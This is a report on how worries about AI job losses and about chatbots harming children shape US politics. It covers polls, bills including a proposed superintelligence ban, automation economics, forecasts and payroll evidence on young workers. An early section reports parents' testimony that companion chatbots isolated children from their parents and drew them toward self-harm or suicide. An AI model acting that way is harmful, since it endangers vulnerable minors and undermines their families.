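# AI, Jobs and Children in US Politics: The Evidence and the Policy Options

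## How jobs and children became central to the American argument over AI

Two worries dominate the American political argument about artificial intelligence (AI): that AI will take people's jobs, and that AI products, above all chatbots that talk like a friend, harm children. Politicians in both parties raise these worries, and by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed remedies ranging from longer unemployment benefits to a permanent ban on AI more capable than people.

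AI's effects on jobs and children became political issues only recently. In the 2024 presidential campaign, both candidates presented themselves as champions of workers, but AI's effect on work was absent from the policy agenda, according to *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a study from Brookings, a Washington research institute. The study attributes this to a strong economy, low unemployment and the difficulty of telling how AI was affecting work. The issue gained attention in 2026, as an election approached, college graduates struggled to find jobs, and companies such as Meta laid off thousands of people while announcing a turn to AI. Parents brought concerns about children to Congress, telling a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that chatbots had drawn their children into self-harm or suicide.

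In this report, *AI exposure* is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. A high score does not mean that the job will disappear. A translator who starts from AI drafts, for example, may end up with more work or with none. *Displacement* is the loss of work because AI does the tasks. It includes people who are never hired as a result, and who don't appear in layoff announcements. A *companion chatbot* is one that a company designs, or that people use, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Legal definitions differ, which matters because people can use a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a companion even if no one sells it as one. A *minor* is a person under 18, unless a law or study sets another age.

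### Who raises the worries

The best-known voices on the left are Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They talk about ownership and power. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reported that Casar wants Democrats to be "AI populists" who side with working people against a technology that he says will "make a few billionaires into trillionaires". Sanders includes children in the same argument. In his Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he listed the economy, emotional well-being and the raising of children among the things AI will transform.

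Republicans who want rules on AI have more often started with its effects on families. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama and Sanders gave separate interviews on the same CNN program in December 2025. *Lawmakers sound the alarm on AI’s impact on children, jobs* (Daniels, 2025) reported that both called for technology companies to be held accountable for what they build. Britt spoke of children whose chatbots "had isolated them from their parents, had talked to them about suicide", according to RSN's *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*. She co-sponsors the GUARD Act, a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

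Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has worked with Democrats on both issues. He chaired the 2025 hearing with the parents, introduced the GUARD Act with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and joined Mark Warner of Virginia on a bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs. Other worker bills followed. Many of those before Congress in October 2026 would create training programs for people whose jobs disappear, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

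Their opponents fear that regulation will slow growth and innovation, and that the country will lose its lead over China as a result. President Donald Trump is the most powerful of these opponents. His administration's AI plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. In September 2026 he was still resisting calls for more oversight, even though some came from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brookings rejects as simplistic the premise that any rule on AI development must endanger innovation.

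Members of Congress have sought both to promote the use of AI and to regulate it. Within about ten days around July 4, 2026, they introduced bills to use AI against childhood cancer and tax fraud, and others to require chatbot safeguards for minors. Constantin (2026) judged in *Congress's AI bill pile-up* that almost none of the bills were likely to pass.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) includes a broad question on jobs. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers worries about jobs and children in identical terms, which makes them easier to compare. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked one of the more specific questions about chatbots and minors.

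| Pollster | Question, in short | Answers | Sample and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Over the next 20 years, will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs? | 71% fewer, 5% more, 10% not much difference, 14% not sure | 3,488 adults, June 22–28, 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | What impact will AI have on employment and jobs over the next 10 years? | 58% negative, 12% positive | 1,320 adults, June 16–July 19, 2026 |
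| Annenberg Public Policy Center | What impact will it have on children's safety online? | 61% negative, 11% positive | Same survey |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | How worried are you about losing your job, or hours, to AI? | 29% worried, 41% not worried, 30% not working | 1,330 adults, February 17–March 20, 2026 |
| ARI | Agree or disagree: prohibit under-16s from using chatbots built for romantic or erotic relationships | 82% agree, including 68% who agree strongly | Over 2,000 registered voters, February 13–15, 2026 |

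More people now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In August 2024, 64% of adults told Pew they expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30, the share has risen from 61% to 73% (McClain and Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). People are less worried about their own jobs. In a Gallup survey, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Annenberg's figure is about 41% when people without a job are excluded, but its question also covers shorter hours. A person can consistently expect fewer jobs in 20 years and feel safe in their current one. All of these surveys measure expectations, so they are not evidence that AI has put anyone out of work.

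Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans on both of Annenberg's questions. On jobs, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expect AI to have a negative effect. On children's safety, the figures are 66% and 57%. The smaller gap on children's safety fits with that issue being less partisan, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, since each party's group had about 500 to 650 people.

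Polls on children should be read with more caution, because groups with a stake in the answer commissioned several of them. National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026), a press release attacking a bill, reported that eight in ten of 1,511 public-school parents wanted Congress to pass "meaningful" child protections. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9 to 1 margin* described the choice before Congress as stopping "predatory behaviors by A.I. chatbots" or shielding a vital industry. Few people will reject protection for children when a question leaves out the drawbacks, such as age checks for adults too. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a drawback but asked about AI in general, and 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development.

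Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The percentages varied with the wording of the question. Many people chose a middle answer when one was offered, including 37% in Pew's survey.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of both parties' voters gave high priority to protecting workers, and also to promoting innovation. They differ more on how serious they think AI's risks are. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very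 serious.

### What the midterms changed

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54 of 100 and, by an Associated Press estimate, took about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). From January 2027 they can open investigations, bargain over spending, pass bills and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Sanders has been the senior minority member of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and the person in that post usually becomes chair when the majority changes hands.

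Trump can still veto bills. *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026) reported that he has promised both to use the veto and to work with Democrats. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and Democrats are about 35 votes short in the House and up to 13 short in the Senate. Any law on AI therefore needs either the president's signature or many Republican votes. The records of Britt and Hawley suggest that those votes are easier to find for a bill to protect children than for a tax on AI.

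The vote also did not settle what Democrats want. Their new members include democratic socialists and moderates from states that Trump carried. Voters' clearest verdict on AI was about data centers, not jobs or children. They passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

### The proposal to ban superintelligence

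The most sweeping bill to draw on worries about both jobs and children is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced it on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Sanders and Casar unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which such systems would need federal approval before release. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, Cappelletti reported, while giving it little chance of passing in the Republican Congress of the time.

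Sanders took it up again on December 2, when he declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. Curi (2026) had announced the speech that morning in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*. Sanders listed job security and children's emotional well-being among the things AI threatens, though his final concern was the future of humanity. The declaration has no legal force, since only a president can declare a national emergency, but Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects him to try again in January with a Senate majority behind him.

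Opponents argue that a pause would hold back medicine and economic growth and let China take the lead in AI. The bill includes an instruction to seek international agreements, which partly addresses the concern about China, but other countries may decline. Sanders has responded to the charge of being "anti-innovation" by saying he would "rather be safe than sorry".

The bill's definition of superintelligence is a separate difficulty. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that this would criminalize AI already in use. The objection has merit, because "match" is a much lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

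If the definition does spare existing systems, the bill does little to address worries about jobs and children, because employers and children could keep using the AI they already have. Public support for stopping AI development is also weaker than the general unease suggests. Quinnipiac University found 30% in favor of stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated and 47% in favor of slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that the public wants to slow development but not stop it.

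### Why the two worries travel together

Concerns about jobs and about children involve the same few companies. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and politicians can appeal to that distrust by talking about layoffs or about children's use of chatbots. Parents also connect the two issues when they ask about their own child's economic future, which Brookings lists among the questions people have about AI. Pairing the issues can also help build support in Congress, because child safety attracts Republicans who would not support a larger welfare state.

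Jobs and child safety have little in common as research problems. The employment question is whether, on average across a labor market, there is less work, or worse-paid work, than there would have been without AI. Child safety often involves rare but severe harm from a particular product. If ten million minors used a chatbot and it contributed to grave harm for one in 100,000 of them, 100 children would be harmed, but a survey of 1,000 users would almost certainly miss them all.

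The remedies for children and workers differ for the same reason. A company can redesign a chatbot, a legislature can bar minors from using it, and a family can sue its maker. A worker who loses out to AI often can't blame a particular product or sue anyone, because the cause may be a competitor's software or a job that an employer never created. Most proposals for workers therefore replace income, pay for training or change what employers gain by automating. They also affect far more of the economy than a rule about companion chatbots does, so the argument about growth is a stronger objection to them.

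### Correlations, causal estimates and case reports

Two things are *correlated* when they vary together. If employment grows more slowly in occupations with high AI exposure, the cause may be AI, high interest rates, or a correction after a hiring boom in the same industries. If teenagers who spend hours with companion chatbots report more loneliness, the chatbots may be making them lonely, or lonely teenagers may be seeking out chatbots. Survey answers collected only once are consistent with both explanations.

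A *causal estimate* measures how much difference AI made by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, so researchers need a stand-in. The best way to get one is random assignment. If researchers give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, any later gap between the halves that is too large to be chance comes from the chatbot. Where random assignment is impossible, researchers look for events that resemble it, such as a rule that takes effect in one state but not in its neighbor. The estimate is then only as good as the assumption that outcomes in the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way. Any causal estimate also describes only the people and period studied, so four weeks of data on adults are weak evidence about the effects on a 13-year-old over a year.

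A *case report* is a detailed account of one event, such as a teenager's death with the chat logs that preceded it, or a company's replacement of its support staff. It can establish that something happens and sometimes how, step by step, which averages hide. Because it leaves out everyone to whom nothing happened, it cannot establish how often. A report that comes from a lawsuit is also one side's version until a court has tested it. A handful of well-documented cases may still be reason enough to change a product that endangers children. But layoff stories, however many, cannot establish a claim about the labor market, because employers lay off or fire more than a million Americans in an ordinary month for many reasons.

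## What economic theory and forecasts say about AI and employment

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks rather than jobs. A paralegal, for example, searches documents, drafts letters, calls clients and tracks deadlines. Software may take over the searching without changing the other tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the model that much later work on AI builds on.

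In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and a firm gives each one to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. When a new technology becomes cheaper than a worker at some task, the firm automates the task and needs less labor for each unit it makes. Economists call this the displacement effect. Automation also lowers the firm's costs. If the firm then cuts its prices, customers buy more, and it needs more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks also appear at which people are better than machines, such as checking an AI system's output, and these raise the demand for labor again. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

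The net effect on employment can be positive or negative, because the first effect removes work and the other two add it. Displacement depends on how many tasks the machine takes over, while the productivity effect depends on how much money it saves. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker can therefore be worse for employment than a much more productive one, because it displaces as many people but hardly lowers prices. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) concludes from this literature that the effect on jobs and wages can't be inferred from a machine's productivity alone.

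The historical record includes both job losses and new kinds of work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which reviews the research, reports that one more industrial robot per thousand US workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. It also reports that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But nothing in the model guarantees that new work will arrive soon or suit the people who lost the old work.

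Forecasters have gone wrong by treating one task as a whole job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five or perhaps ten years. AI is now common in medical imaging, yet radiologists are in short supply, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, judge how urgent a finding is and sign off on reports. An aging population has also raised demand for scans, so the case doesn't prove that AI creates work for radiologists.

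A job with many tasks protects a worker less if AI can do most of those tasks in sequence. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that nearly all forecasts assume automation removes one task at a time and leaves a person to coordinate the rest. AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps on their own, can take over some of that coordination.

### When lower prices create more work

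Suppose AI raises output per worker in one industry by 25 percent. Each unit then takes 20 percent less labor (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). If labor is the only cost and firms pass on the whole saving, the price also falls by 20 percent. The effect on employment depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. A 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 0.5 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 1.5 percent if it is 1.5.

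If the elasticity stays constant as the price falls, sales relative to their old level are 0.8 raised to the power of minus the elasticity. Each worker now produces 25 percent more, so employment relative to its old level is that figure divided by 1.25.

| Price elasticity | Sales (before = 1) | Employment (before = 1) | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8^(−0.5) = 1.118 | 1.118 ÷ 1.25 = 0.894 | about −11% |
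| 1.0 | 0.8^(−1) = 1.250 | 1.250 ÷ 1.25 = 1.000 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.8^(−1.5) = 1.398 | 1.398 ÷ 1.25 = 1.118 | about +12% |

The same technology therefore cuts jobs in an industry whose customers already buy about as much as they want, and adds jobs in one where high prices had kept many customers from buying. People probably won't file more tax returns because tax preparation gets cheaper, but many new customers may buy custom software if its price falls.

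The example also assumes that wages and working hours stay the same, that the AI costs nothing, and that nothing else changes demand. The assumption about prices matters most. If firms keep half of the saving and cut prices by only 10 percent, employment falls by about 6 percent even at an elasticity of 1.5. Elasticities can also shrink as a product gets cheaper and people want little more of it, so an elasticity measured at today's prices may overstate how much demand would grow after a large price cut.

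The result for one industry also does not carry over to the whole economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend about 11 percent less on the product and can spend that money on things other people make. At 1.5, they spend about 12 percent more, and some of that increase may come out of other industries' sales.

### What happened to telephone operators

Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the national network, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities before and after automation with similar cities that had not yet automated. They focused on young, white, American-born women, who held most of these jobs. In cities that automated, the number of these women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Operator jobs had made up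 about 2 percent of the group's employment. Because turnover was high, as many as 10 to 15 percent of some cohorts may have lost a potential first job.

Women who came of working age later were about as likely to have a job as women before them. More of them became typists, secretaries or food service workers. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which fits the idea that new tasks appear when labor becomes available. But the margin of error on the employment estimate is wide enough to include a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, so the growth in those other occupations is an important part of the evidence.

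The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individuals from one census to the next, using family-tree records to trace women who changed their names when they married. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later than similar women whose jobs had not been automated. Among operators of all ages who still worked, automation raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points.

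Competition from Chinese imports in the 2000s followed a similar pattern. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research showing that employment in the hardest-hit places generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people entered those labor markets, not because people who had lost their jobs were rehired. A rebound in total employment therefore doesn't show that displaced workers have recovered.

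AI's effects on workers could turn out better or worse than those of mechanical telephone switching. Operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today are likely to. But mechanical switching eliminated one occupation, while AI affects many at once, including the clerical work that took in women who would once have been operators. Feigenbaum and Gross also found signs that displacement outweighed new demand in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those where the Great Depression had weakened the economy.

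### Why entrants may be hit first

Even if newcomers adapt best, they may be the workers to worry about most, because of the kind of knowledge they bring. *Codified knowledge* is what people can write down in textbooks, manuals or computer code, and AI models are trained on this material. *Tacit knowledge* is what people pick up by doing a job and can't fully explain, such as a sense of which client is about to leave. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. AI may therefore replace what they offer while making veterans, who can tell a good draft from a bad one, more productive. Employers can also stop hiring juniors without firing anyone. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has lagged, though AI is only one possible cause.

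A drop in junior jobs could also leave the economy with fewer skilled workers later. Dynan and colleagues describe junior positions as a kind of apprenticeship, in which people do useful work while learning to do senior work. Employers provide too few of these positions even without AI, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. If AI does the simple work that used to cover a junior's pay, employers have even less reason to train anyone.

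Other evidence supports the opposite view, that AI helps beginners most. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* summarizes the first large field study of generative AI at work, in which access to an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and lower-skilled workers. An assistant can give a beginner the answer that an experienced colleague would have given. Employers might then hire beginners for work that used to require years of practice.

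The two arguments concern different uses of AI. A beginner gains from an AI assistant but not from an agent that does the whole assignment for a manager. Even with an assistant, higher productivity leads to more hiring only if there is enough extra work to do, as in the elasticity example. A study of people who already have jobs can't show how AI affects hiring, because it leaves out the people employers never hired.

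Even if AI affects early-career workers first, it may not hurt them most. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* suggests that they may be the most resilient, because they can change occupations more easily than older colleagues. The telephone study supports this, provided that other entry-level jobs are growing.

### Forecasts of how soon

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known warning about AI and jobs in May 2025. He said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years, and he named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. In a labor force of about 170 million, that rate would mean 17 to 34 million people out of work.

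Amodei knows what his company is building, but he also has a commercial interest in it, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cautions against treating such statements by executives as systematic evidence. Chicago Booth Review objects that forecasts of this kind go straight from what AI can do to what will happen to workers, without accounting for whether a task can be separated from the job or whether new tasks will appear. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. That doesn't refute Amodei's warning, which covers the five years to May 2030.

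The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects even faster change in what AI can do. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

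Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. They extended this and other recent trends forward in several ways, and most of the simple projections have the AI researcher arriving in the second half of 2027 or in 2028. The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner.

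The group has published enough numbers for others to judge its record. Earlier in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Progress then sped up more than the group had expected. Less than three months before the November update, the chance of the current speed-up was under 4 percent in even the group's most aggressive forecast. Errors of this size in both directions are a reason to treat the dates as rough, but not to dismiss them.

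Still, the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and employers may take much longer to use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this their central point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. Much white-collar work is open-ended, so people who judge AI by its success on easily checked tasks may overestimate how many jobs it can do.

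AT&T, for example, was slow to replace its telephone operators with mechanical switching. Inventors had developed the technology by the 1880s, but the company began to automate only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) found that the operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business, so AT&T could not replace them without changing the rest.

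A company adopting AI faces similar obstacles, but it can also use AI to redesign its procedures, which AT&T could not do with a telephone switch. The dispute is largely over how much this helps. If AI becomes capable enough to remove the obstacles itself, the AI Futures Project's dates matter a great deal for employment. If people still have to approve changes, reorganize work and take responsibility, job losses could come years after those dates, even if the project is right about when AI gains the abilities.

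### Four scenarios for jobs, output and federal debt

Given this uncertainty, Dynan and colleagues estimated how several scenarios would affect the federal budget. They started from Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections and assumed faster growth in *total factor productivity*, the output a business gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The CBO expects this productivity to grow by 1.1 percent a year over the next three decades.

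| Scenario | Added productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who receives the added income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | +16% | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Greater inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth by income | +16% | 49 points lower |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | +16% | 49 points lower |
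| Capital wins, permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | +35% | 49 points lower |

All changes are relative to the CBO's projections, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In the third scenario, unemployment rises by 1 percentage point and the share of adults in the labor force falls by 1 point. About 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time, more than the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. In the fourth scenario, which is still much milder than Amodei's warning, unemployment rises by 2 points and that share falls by 4.

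The scenarios show that growth can reduce federal debt while many workers do badly. The fourth scenario adds twice as much productivity growth as the second but reduces debt no further, because the government taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. If the added income went to both capital and labor in the top fifth, debt would be 94 points lower instead of 49. That would leave more room in the budget for the responses the economists consider, which range from longer unemployment benefits to public ownership of businesses.

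Dynan and colleagues assume the job losses in these scenarios rather than estimate them, and they decline to say how likely each scenario is. In the third, they also assume that extra work or skill among those still employed makes up for the lost labor. Without that assumption, GDP would be lower and debt would fall by less. They leave out some milder possibilities, including that AI has little effect or that it mainly helps people outside the top fifth.

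They also assume that jobs disappear at a moderate pace, over one decade in the third scenario and three in the fourth. When demand for a skill fades slowly, some workers retire and young people choose other fields, so employers lay off fewer people. If AI that could do all white-collar work arrived before 2028 and employers adopted it quickly, there would be little time for these adjustments.

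## What payroll and government data show about employment so far

In early December 2026, the United States was adding almost no jobs, but unemployment was low. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent.

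The two numbers come from different surveys. The bureau asks employers how many people are on their payrolls, but it calculates the unemployment rate from the *Current Population Survey* (CPS), a monthly survey of households. People generally count as unemployed only if they have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks, so the rate can fall because people stop looking. The labor force shrank by 178,000 in November and by about a million over the past year.

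It also takes fewer new jobs to hold unemployment steady when the labor force is shrinking. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November and 71,000 a month over the year so far. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker argued that 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is close to zero.

Totals like these can't isolate AI's effect, because AI may remove work in one industry while company spending on it creates work in another. Rainey, for example, credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Researchers looking for displacement therefore compare jobs that AI could largely do with jobs that it could not.

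### How researchers score jobs for AI exposure

The most common exposure score comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They took a list of the tasks in each occupation from a federal database and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rate them. A task gets full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if the model would need additional software to do so (Meng and Chen, 2026, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

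Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. If a model could halve the time for three of them on its own, and for another four with extra software, the occupation scores (3 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Researchers then rank occupations by score and usually divide them into fifths.

This score measures what a 2023 model could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use AI. Anthropic matches conversations with its model Claude to occupational tasks and sorts them into *automating use*, in which AI does a task in place of a worker, and *complementary use*, in which AI helps a worker do it. The index covers only Anthropic's customers, so it can misrepresent occupations where people prefer other products.

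Both methods give high scores mainly to office work, so comparing jobs by exposure partly means comparing office jobs with manual and personal-service jobs. Anything else that hurts office jobs can then look like an effect of AI, and most disputes about the evidence stem from this problem.

### Young workers in ADP's payroll records

The study that dominates the debate is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million US workers. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Unlike the CPS, the sample includes enough people in their early twenties to track them by occupation each month.

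The economists found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The youngest workers fared worse. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. The study's main measure is the *kept-pace gap*, the percentage by which employment in exposed jobs falls short of what it would be had it grown as fast as in less-exposed jobs. For these young workers the gap is 19 percent, because employment ended at 0.89 times its starting level in the exposed jobs and 1.10 times in the others, and 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew about 10 percent.

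About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in less-exposed jobs, so it does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job to AI. Some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and trains as an electrician lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less-exposed ones. Exposed occupations held about 57 percent of young workers' jobs in November 2022, so the decline in those occupations reduced young workers' total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations added back about 4 percent, leaving the total 1.9 percent lower. Employment rose in every older age group.

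Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13 percent and then 16 percent, which aren't comparable with the 19 percent figure. The earlier figures came from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so that one company's bad year would not look like an effect of exposure. The 19 percent figure is the kept-pace gap, which requires no such modeling. That gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

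The new measure is easier to understand, but the old one was a stricter test. The old measure's results have become less stable since the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in many missing occupation codes. The firm-level regressions still point to a decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but their precision now varies with the sample of firms.

The divergence came from hiring. Since 2022, employers have hired more slowly, and workers of all ages have left or lost their jobs less often. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, but hiring rates diverged between the two groups.

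Young workers' employment growth also varied with how people in their occupation used AI. For each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) by which automating use was higher, employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Complementary use had no clear association with young workers' employment, but was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider these differences their most direct evidence about the mechanism, because a general slump in office work would not obviously affect occupations differently depending on how people in them use AI. Still, people may hand whole tasks to AI mainly where the work is routine, and employers may cut routine entry-level work first in any slow market.

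The study's sixth and last finding is that base pay changed little with exposure to AI. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so some pay cuts could be missing from the data.

### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured how much of the change in employment AI caused. Any other explanation would need a factor that affected the same jobs over the same years. The economists tested several such factors by adjusting for other characteristics of occupations. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths, in percentage points, for 22-to-25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026.

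| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of job ads that offer remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and college share together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

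The estimates in the last two rows do not differ from zero at the conventional 5 percent level of significance.

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that this explains much of what looks like an effect of AI. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) summarizes their case that when the economy slows, employers stop hiring and fewer people quit, so the openings through which young people enter the workforce disappear.

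Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates began to fall. But the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss how expensive borrowing affected software or consulting firms.

**Remote work.** Managers may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably when they adjusted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records, and the link remained. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data, and neither result shows that the other is wrong.

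Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and a 2022 tax change stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. But one of the economists' more convincing replies is that the estimate hardly changes when they leave out computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

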